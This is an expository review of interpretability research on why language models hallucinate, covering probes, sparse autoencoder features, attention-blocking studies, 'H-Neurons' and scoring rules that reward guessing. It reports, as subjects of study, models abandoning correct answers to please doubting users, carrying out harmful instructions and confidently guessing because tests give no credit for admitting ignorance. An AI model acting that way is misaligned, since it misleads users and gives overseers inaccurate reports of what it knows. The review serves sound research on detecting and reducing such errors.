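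Removing the claims to which the base model gave a low probability raised the share of supported claims by 9 percentage points with hardly any refusals, so not all of the improvement came from refusing. Training on the base model's own responses didn't help, probably because some of them were false.

Becker and colleagues also report an effect when they varied only the share of known claims in the training data. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports consistent results with a method that weights training examples by how well the model knows them. Models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but better at expressing uncertainty about questions they couldn't answer.

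These later results support Kang's practical advice more than the full hypothesis. They show that training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, but not whether its false answers follow the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples, as Llama 2's choice between B and C did.

### What happens inside when the input means nothing?

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave models input with little or no meaning, rather than questions about unknown subjects, and looked at which features became active. They first showed 1.3 million pictures of random noise to CLIP, a model that represents images, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the resulting hidden states for each layer. They then checked which of 50,000 ordinary photographs activated each feature most.

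Although the autoencoders were trained only on noise, many of their features each responded to photographs that shared a theme. Some features could also change the model's labels. When the researchers added one of them to the hidden states for 32 unrelated photographs, the model gave all 32 that feature's label. So even random noise can activate meaningful directions in the model's hidden states.

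They found something similar with text when they shuffled the words of ordinary passages and fed the result to Pythia-160M, a small language model. Text with single words shuffled activated an average of 81 more features at layer 9 than normal text did. The increase was smaller when they kept longer runs of words together. We might have expected fewer features to be active, since shuffled text has less meaning.

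The researchers trained this autoencoder on ordinary text, so it may need these extra features just to reconstruct an unusual hidden state, even if the model has not read more concepts into the text. Shuffled words are also very different from a clear question about an unknown person.

The link to hallucination comes from another experiment, in which Gemma 2B-IT, a small chatbot, summarised 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). Suresh and colleagues tried to predict these scores from the features that were active while Gemma read the article, before it wrote anything. Features from layer 11 worked best, explaining 27% of the variation in scores for articles not used to fit the prediction. They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Features from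 layer 18 had no predictive value.

The researchers then took the quarter of summaries with the highest hallucination scores and switched off the ten features in layer 11, out of 16,384, that were most closely linked to hallucination. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, so most of the hallucination remained. Part of this fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked these summaries for their high scores.

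A forecast that is right 73% of the time could help decide which summaries to check, but it is weak evidence about invented birthdays, because Gemma was given the whole article and its errors came from misusing information rather than lacking it. The researchers report that their method also did well on several sets of short questions, but they did not test it on the largest models.

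## Do false answers run through the same machinery as true ones?

When a model wrongly answers that Obama was born in Chicago, it may go through the same internal steps as when it correctly answers "Honolulu". If so, its hidden states might reveal little about which answer is false. To test this, researchers compared how models produce false answers with an existing account of how they recall facts correctly.

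### How a model recalls a fact

The account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The researchers used only prompts that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

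Besides attention, each layer of these models has a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token ("Music").
2. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, reaches the last token of the prompt ("by").
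3. In the upper layers, the last token attends to the subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

When Cheang and colleagues summarise this account, they leave out the separate step for the relation.

Geva and colleagues studied the first step by passing hidden states through the model's final output stage, which translated them into words. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

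They then blocked the last token's attention to certain words, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the last token before the model looks up the answer.

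For 68% of prompts in GPT-2, attention in at least one layer added an update whose top-scoring token was the final answer. This share fell to 30% when the researchers blocked the subject. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention has to select it from many candidates. The hidden state for "Obama" may well include both Honolulu and Chicago, so a model could follow all three steps and still pick the wrong city.

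The account doesn't cover every answer or every model. Translating hidden states into words is only approximate, especially in early layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs.

### Blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested whether false answers follow the same steps as true ones. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out questions about places because a city, a state and a country could all be acceptable answers, so the test did not cover the Chicago error.

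For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, if blocking changes nothing, to 1, if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. Suppose a model is choosing between two names and gives one a probability of 90%. The divergence is 0.01 if blocking lowers that probability to 80%, and 0.53 if blocking lowers it to 10%.

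Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict threshold. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, perhaps around half. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors that depend on the person's name to some extent.

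### More associated errors about famous people

The two kinds of error occur in answers about different people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often their names appear in training text. The table shows Llama's results for the least and most popular groups.

| Type of answer | Least popular people | Most popular people |
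|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

The model makes far fewer errors about popular people, but a larger share of those errors are associated (14 out of 48, or 29%, compared with about 1% for the least popular people). If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will make up more than the overall 16% of the errors they see.

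The hidden states for people's names followed a similar pattern. Cheang and colleagues measured the length (norm) of each hidden state vector. In Llama, the norms for associated errors were about the same as those for correct answers at every layer. The norms for unassociated errors were smaller in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Earlier research found that names that appear often in training tend to produce longer hidden states. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that the model has stored less about the people in the unassociated group.

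### Can a detector tell them from correct answers?

Next, Cheang and colleagues tested detectors separately on each kind of error. They trained their probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on another 200 of each. They also tried simpler measures, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer. The table shows the AUROC for each detector, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

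| What the detector used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
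| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every detector did much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the best Llama probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. This fits most of the results, but the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is clearly above chance. The hidden state at the last token must contain some information that helps separate these errors from correct answers, and a probe trained on more than 2,000 examples might find more of it.

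The last row of the table suggests that Llama's repeated answers to a question tended to agree with each other when it made an associated error, much as they did when it was right, and to vary more when it made an unassociated one. So false answers that are easier to predict from earlier samples may also be harder to detect.

Teaching a model to decline questions had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same share as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

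Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points, to 33%, on new questions that had led to such errors. The model trained this way refused 23.5% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors.

### Is the argument circular?

Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking to define associated errors, so we should expect blocking attention to affect these errors strongly. They acknowledge this problem and point to other tests.

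In one of these, they corrupted the hidden states of the person's name, one layer at a time. In another, they did the same to the last token of the prompt. In both, the layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, and the effects were weaker for unassociated errors. However, the test on the name is only partly independent of the test that blocked attention to it. Information about the person can reach the last token only through attention, so we would expect both tests to affect many of the same answers.

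The positions of the hidden states are better evidence. At layer 25 of Llama, the last token's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers, and about the same among associated errors. Among unassociated errors the average was 0.5, probably because the wording of the prompt shapes those hidden states more than the person does.

Cheang and colleagues also calculated the silhouette coefficient, which is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, but only 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers. The sorting method ensures that associated errors depend on the person's name, but not that they overlap this closely with correct answers.

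The sorting may have favoured confident answers, though. Hiding the person can change the model's output a lot if it gives one name a probability of 90%, but may change it little if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of common first names. This could partly explain why answer probability was so good at detecting unassociated errors.

Clues in the names themselves probably don't explain most associated errors. A model with no stored associations for a stranger called Giuseppe Moretti may still produce an Italian name for his father, and blocking attention to "Giuseppe Moretti" would change that answer. But if most associated errors arose this way, they should be common for obscure people too, and they made up only 1% of answers about the least popular group.

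A more direct test would be to check whether the false answers classed as associated appear near the person's name in the training text. This is possible for Olmo because its training text is public.

### Where does a probe get its information?

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used attention blocking to test whether a probe's output for a finished answer depends on the question. Cheang's test shows whether the model's answer itself depends on the subject of the question. Luo and colleagues tested 12 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two that reason before answering, on four sets of factual questions.

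Suppose a model correctly answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina. A probe uses the hidden states for the answer to classify it as true or false. Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the key words in the question ("capital" and "South Carolina") in every layer up to the one the probe uses. They called the case *question-anchored* if this changed the probe's classification and *answer-anchored* if it did not.

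This definition has the same circularity problem as Cheang's, so Luo and colleagues ran other tests. Using only correct answers, they replaced the subject of each question with one from another question. For example, a question about the capital of South Carolina would become one about the capital of Ohio while the answer stayed "Columbia", making it false. The probe's classification changed much more often in question-anchored cases. They also removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's estimates changed substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

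It is less clear what the probe uses in answer-anchored cases. The probe can't be comparing the answer with the question, so it may have learned that certain names or phrases often appear in false answers.

Models answered more accurately in question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve more popular subjects. This fits Cheang's finding that models draw on the subject more when they have stored something about it. An associated hallucination would probably be question-anchored, since the answer depends on the subject, but the categories are not equivalent because question-anchored cases include true answers too.

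The studies seem to disagree about how well probes work. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, an ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.89. However, a good overall score can hide poor performance on associated errors. Suppose a detector scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, as Cheang's best probes did. If 84% of errors are unassociated and 16% associated, as in Cheang's data for Llama, its overall AUROC is the weighted average:

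0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89

The distinction between question-anchored and answer-anchored cases can help with detection. In three of the models, Luo and colleagues could predict which kind a case was from unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93. They used these predictions to adjust how strongly the answer attends to the question when the probe reads it. For Llama-3-8B, this raised detection scores from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches. These scores combine all kinds of error, so the improvement on associated errors could be small.

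### Misleading questions and plain ones

The type of question may also affect what happens inside the model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) compares TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions.

Sun, Lu and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that responded to similar texts, which gave 270 groups for Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They used a language model to help describe what each group responds to, and gave the groups names such as "Country Identification". They then compared how active the groups were in true and false answers.

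On TruthfulQA, groups with names such as "Binary Fact-Check" were more active in true answers, and groups linked to looking up countries and celebrities were more active in false ones. The researchers suggest that the model retrieves a familiar association without checking it properly. This resembles overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses the right answer.

The pattern differed on NQ-Open, where "Country Identification" was about 40 units more active in true answers. On TruthfulQA, it was about 39 units more active in false answers. Sun, Lu and colleagues conclude that errors on plain questions come from poor coordination between the parts of the model that retrieve facts.

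The subjects of the questions could explain the change in direction. The researchers measured activity while the model processed the answer, so an answer that mentions a country should activate "Country Identification" whether or not it is true. This group would then be more active in false answers if many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA involve countries, and more active in true answers if NQ-Open's questions about countries are relatively easy. Comparing true and false answers on the same subjects would help rule this out.

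The evidence for poor coordination also has a problem. The preprint describes the connection between two fact-retrieval groups as weaker in false answers and reports a difference of −0.74. But by its own convention, a negative value means the connection is stronger in false answers.

The researchers also built a detector from these patterns. Its average AUROC across six datasets was 0.68 for Gemma2-2B and 0.84 for Gemma2-9B-IT, a larger model trained to follow instructions. Increasing or reducing the activity of selected groups made answers more accurate in both models. These results suggest the groups are relevant to errors, but they don't show that misleading and plain questions cause errors in separate ways. To test this, researchers could adjust the groups linked to errors on TruthfulQA while the model answers plain questions. If the causes are separate, the adjustment should improve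 accuracy much less than it does on TruthfulQA.

### One route or several?

Models probably hallucinate in at least two ways. A model can draw on what it has stored about a subject and select the wrong item, using much the same machinery as for a correct answer. Or it can make little use of the subject and produce something that only has the right form, such as a common first name or a plausible date. Cheang's results support this division for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Luo's results make it more plausible that larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, process familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently, but those results are about a probe's classifications, not how the model produced its answer.

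The boundary between these routes is probably gradual. A false answer about a minor politician's family may draw partly on the little the model learned about that politician and partly on what is typical of politicians' families. Cheang's threshold assigns such an error to one group, even if both routes contributed.

The case for a separate mechanism is weaker for misleading questions. A model that repeats a common misconception may be recalling a strong association, as in Cheang's associated errors. Blocking attention to the subjects of TruthfulQA's questions would show whether the false answers depend on those subjects, as associated errors do.

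The route also doesn't fully determine whether an error will recur. The unassociated errors in Cheang's study varied more between samples, but those questions asked for names and dates, which have many plausible answers. A model that places the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States has no stored facts about the hall, yet it may well give the same country every time because few countries are likely guesses.

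## Why does a model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model that places the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States could have replied that it didn't know. The small models in Lu's tests were able to decline, and nearly always did when the prompt told them to answer only if they knew. Researchers have studied why models often answer anyway by looking at what happens inside them and at how developers train and grade them.

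### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no clear record of such a person.

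To find the cause of the refusal, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs. This stand-in has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others and how much it raised or lowered the likelihood of the next word, then drew the strongest influences as a graph. The graph describes the stand-in rather than Claude, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude and checking whether its output changed as expected.

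In the graph for Batkin, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group that the researchers call "can't answer" pushes it towards starting an apology. The "can't answer" group has the stronger effect. It receives input from features that are active in almost any chat, which suggests that it is on by default. It also receives input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

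The same question about Michael Jordan gives a different graph. Features specific to Jordan activate a group of features for known people and known answers, which suppresses the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features and general features for naming a sport then both lead the model to answer "Basketball". The model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name turns off the default "can't answer" features, so it may not need to detect that he is unknown.

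Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by activating and suppressing the "known answer" features. Activating them in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The default can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

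| Person in the question | "Known" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | Weak or inactive | Correct answer |
| Michael Batkin | Too weak to turn off the default | Active | Declines |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Several weakly active | Partly suppressed | False answer |

When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the "known" features in the Batson prompt, the model invented an answer.

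The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also knew his papers. Recognising a name is a reasonable guide to knowledge, since a model has usually learned more about names it has seen often, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the particular fact the user wants. Recognition could also explain why models in *HalluHard* declined to answer more often about fabricated items than about real but obscure ones, since a model wouldn't recognise a fabricated name and would decline by default.

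The "known" features explain why the model answered at all. It gave the title of a well-known deep learning paper because Karpathy is linked to that field, so the error resembles Cheang's associated hallucinations.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some earlier words rather than others.

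Some results didn't fit their account either. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They generally had to change features far beyond normal levels to affect the output, which suggests that the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy case is also a single example, so it shows that this kind of misfire can happen, but not what share of Claude 3.5 Haiku's hallucinations it causes. To estimate that share, researchers would need to collect many false answers and check how often the "known" features were active.

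### Known and unknown subjects in open models

The research on Claude's features builds on an earlier finding in open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

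They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate the two groups. The score for each feature was

separation = share of known subjects on which it is active − share of unknown subjects on which it is active

A feature that is active on 90% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones has a score of 0.85. For features that detect unknown subjects, the percentage for known subjects is subtracted from the percentage for unknown ones. Since a feature might work only for basketball players, the researchers calculated a score for each of the four types of subject and judged the feature by its lowest score. The best features were in the middle layers.

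In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect refusals by putting 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. It declined much less often when they altered its weights so that no component could produce output in that feature's direction. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

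These changes were also large, since the vector the researchers added was about twice as long as the hidden state. The effect of removing the direction is therefore important evidence that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it to some extent.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions, but the features they found still controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that initial training produces a signal of familiarity, which later training connects to replies such as "I don't have access to that information". Gemma 2's developers included examples in that later training to encourage such replies.

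The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the upper layers' attention to the subject, even when the subject was well known. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a model more likely to decline and less able to use what little it has stored. If the model answers anyway, the result could be one of Cheang's unassociated hallucinations, in which the subject has little influence on the answer.

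A model's answers about its own knowledge can differ from this internal signal. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular subject, and it favoured "yes" over "no" even for subjects it didn't know. Strengthening the entity features shifted these replies only slightly in the expected direction.

They repeated the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found similar but weaker effects. Lindsey used a different method and extended the finding to a commercial model. But both groups asked about named people and things, so we know less about questions without a clear subject.

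Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of uncertainty about the answer rather than the subject. They compared the right and wrong answers of Gemma 2B IT, an older chatbot, leaving out the questions it declined. The best feature, measured before the model began to answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to statements about unknown or undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

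A signal like this might have caught the Karpathy error, because it could be active when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. But chatbots also make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so the signal may still partly measure how familiar the subject is. Testing it only on well-known subjects would help show whether it also detects missing facts.

### A small set of neurons

Features are directions that combine many numbers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether individual neurons, the basic units of the MLPs, could also predict hallucinations. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the following method:

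1. Ask each TriviaQA question ten times, with random sampling. Keep 1,000 questions that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without ever declining.
2. Find the tokens that contain the answer itself, ignoring filler such as "The answer is".
3. Measure each neuron's contribution to those tokens, by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the MLP's total output.
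4. Train a classifier to pick out false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forces most neurons' weights to zero.
5. Label the neurons that still have positive weights "H-Neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons.

The method selected between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000. The table shows how often the classifier was right on new answers, half of them hallucinations. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

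| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

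Most of these results are well above chance, and it is impressive that a classifier trained on general trivia also works on biomedical questions. But Gao and colleagues overstate how robust the method is. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing on questions about invented subjects. The highest scores on those questions may also be misleading. The only faithful reply to a question about something that doesn't exist is to decline or correct the user, so the classifiers may have learned to tell refusals from answers, which is easier than telling false answers from true ones.

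Next, the researchers multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of behaviour:

- accepting a false premise, such as the idea that cats have feathers
- following misleading information in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
- carrying out harmful instructions

All four generally became more common as the factor increased, but there were exceptions. For example, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, gave in to users' doubts more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when it is untrue or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer about an unknown person for much the same reason that it agrees with a user who is wrong.

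But the four tests don't all measure a fault. The misleading-information test scores a model as over-compliant if it follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training, while NQ-Swap, which Zhang and colleagues used to study overshadowing, scores following an altered document as correct. If the H-Neurons make models rely more on their prompts, amplifying these neurons could increase some hallucinations and reduce others.

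Gao and colleagues also examined when the H-Neurons begin to predict hallucinations. The classifiers they trained on the chat models scored above chance on all six corresponding base models. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. In most of the models, later training also changed the weights of the H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. So the signal that predicts hallucinations seems to arise during initial training, as Ferrando's entity features do. These comparisons don't show that the neurons already cause over-compliance in base models.

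### Are these neurons special?

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the claim using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA alone, as Gao did. Its accuracy, averaged equally over true and false answers, was 71% on TriviaQA and 78% on biomedical questions. Gao's figures for the same model were 77% and 71%.

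They also found that changing the neurons has a small effect on the models' answers. Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and the researchers take them as support for Gao's claim that the neurons have a causal role.

The drop in accuracy is puzzling, since we might expect a model to be more accurate without the neurons that make it hallucinate. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the models declined more questions. The change to the neurons may also have done some general damage, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't test. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy as well, by 0.6 points in Gemma and 1.9 points in MedGemma.

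The comparison with random neurons also leaves some doubt. For Gemma, the paper lists a score of 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. This appears to be the accuracy with those neurons switched off. If so, more than half of the 2.4-point drop would have happened with random neurons too.

The clearest problem is with the claim that these particular neurons matter. The method selected 22 neurons for Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it didn't select. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty in the classifier tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps.

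To see how often this happened, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. When they tried a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were among the highest-ranked.

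No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. But a classifier trained on one kind still worked to some extent on the others, even when the two sets had no neurons in common. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry information about likely errors, and the method selects only a few of them. Developers could use the selected neurons as a warning sign, but removing them probably wouldn't stop hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the tests of false premises, flattery or harmful instructions, so the evidence for a link to over-compliance still comes from Gao's experiments.

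### Does the signal reach the output?

If models carry a signal of uncertainty before they learn to decline, they may still answer because the signal has too little influence on what they write. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that this is the main cause of hallucination. They compared factual questions that models usually get right with uncertain questions, which were either impossible to answer or ones that models often get wrong. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for each group and took the line between the two averages as the direction of uncertainty.

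Their most striking experiment connects this signal directly to the output. They trained a classifier on hidden states from a middle or later layer to estimate the probability that a question was uncertain. They then changed the model's raw score for a word such as "unsure" before it chose its next token:

new score = old score + γ × probability that the question is uncertain

The researchers choose the value of γ. On uncertain questions, the share of refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

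These figures make the method look better than it is, because they cover only uncertain questions. A large enough γ will produce a refusal whenever the classifier gives even a modest probability. Suppose "unsure" starts 15 points behind the model's preferred word and the classifier gives a probability of 95%. With γ at 20, the score for "unsure" rises by 19 points, which puts it ahead. The method's value therefore depends on how rarely it declines questions that the model could answer. The factual and uncertain questions also came from different sources, so the classifier may have relied partly on their style.

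Both models were also base models, which nobody had trained to decline, so it isn't surprising that they never did. This result fits Ferrando's suggestion that the signal exists before later training connects it to refusals.

Ruscio and Thompson also claim that the hidden states for uncertain questions vary in two to three times as many dimensions as those for factual ones, but their table for three language models gives ratios of only about 1.3 to 1.6. The larger ratio comes from an image generator, with 12.5 dimensions for paradoxical prompts and 5.0 for ordinary ones.

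Evidence is mixed on whether the uncertainty signal is only weakly connected to the output. In early layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny push along the direction of uncertainty changed the output about as much as a push in a random direction (12.76 against 12.74 on a measure of sensitivity), so the model doesn't seem especially sensitive or insensitive to uncertainty. In Llama's late layers, larger pushes along the uncertainty direction changed the model's top choice 66% of the time, compared with 43% for random directions. In Qwen, the difference was often small.

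The researchers also calculated which change to the hidden states would make words such as "unknown" more likely, and found that it was almost at right angles to the direction of uncertainty. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would usually be nearly at right angles too, so this is what we would expect if training had never linked uncertainty to those words. It doesn't show that training had suppressed a link.

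Ruscio and Thompson's best-supported claim is that hidden states contain information about which questions are answerable. Their stronger claim, that models hallucinate because this information fails to reach the output, is plausible for base models but fits the Karpathy error less well. In that case, the information that the name was familiar did reach the output, and it was misleading.

### Tests that reward guessing

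How well a finished chatbot uses its internal signals of uncertainty depends on what its developers reward. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations in base models partly to facts that appear only once in the training data, but they attribute chatbots' continued guessing after further training to how tests are scored. Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining, even if the chance of being right is only 1 in 365.

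When a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits its doubts. Developers who choose models by their scores will tend to choose the guesser. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its guidelines, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

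They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure would lose 0.6. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses 1 point, the same amount that a right answer gains, as in the main score of AA-Omniscience.

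Kalai and colleagues want well-known tests to penalize wrong answers, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise, answering most questions and answering only a few could both be reasonable, and the ranking would depend on a penalty that the instructions didn't mention. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's score when its search finds nothing.

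The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much these tests contribute to hallucination in practice. The best direct evidence is Kang's experiment with Llama 2 7B, which learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when it lost points for declining and to decline them when it didn't. Kalai's review shows how the tests are scored, but it doesn't show how strongly developers train commercial chatbots to do well on them.

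Developers also have reasons to discourage guessing. Gemma 2's training included examples of refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, although the test alone can't show this.

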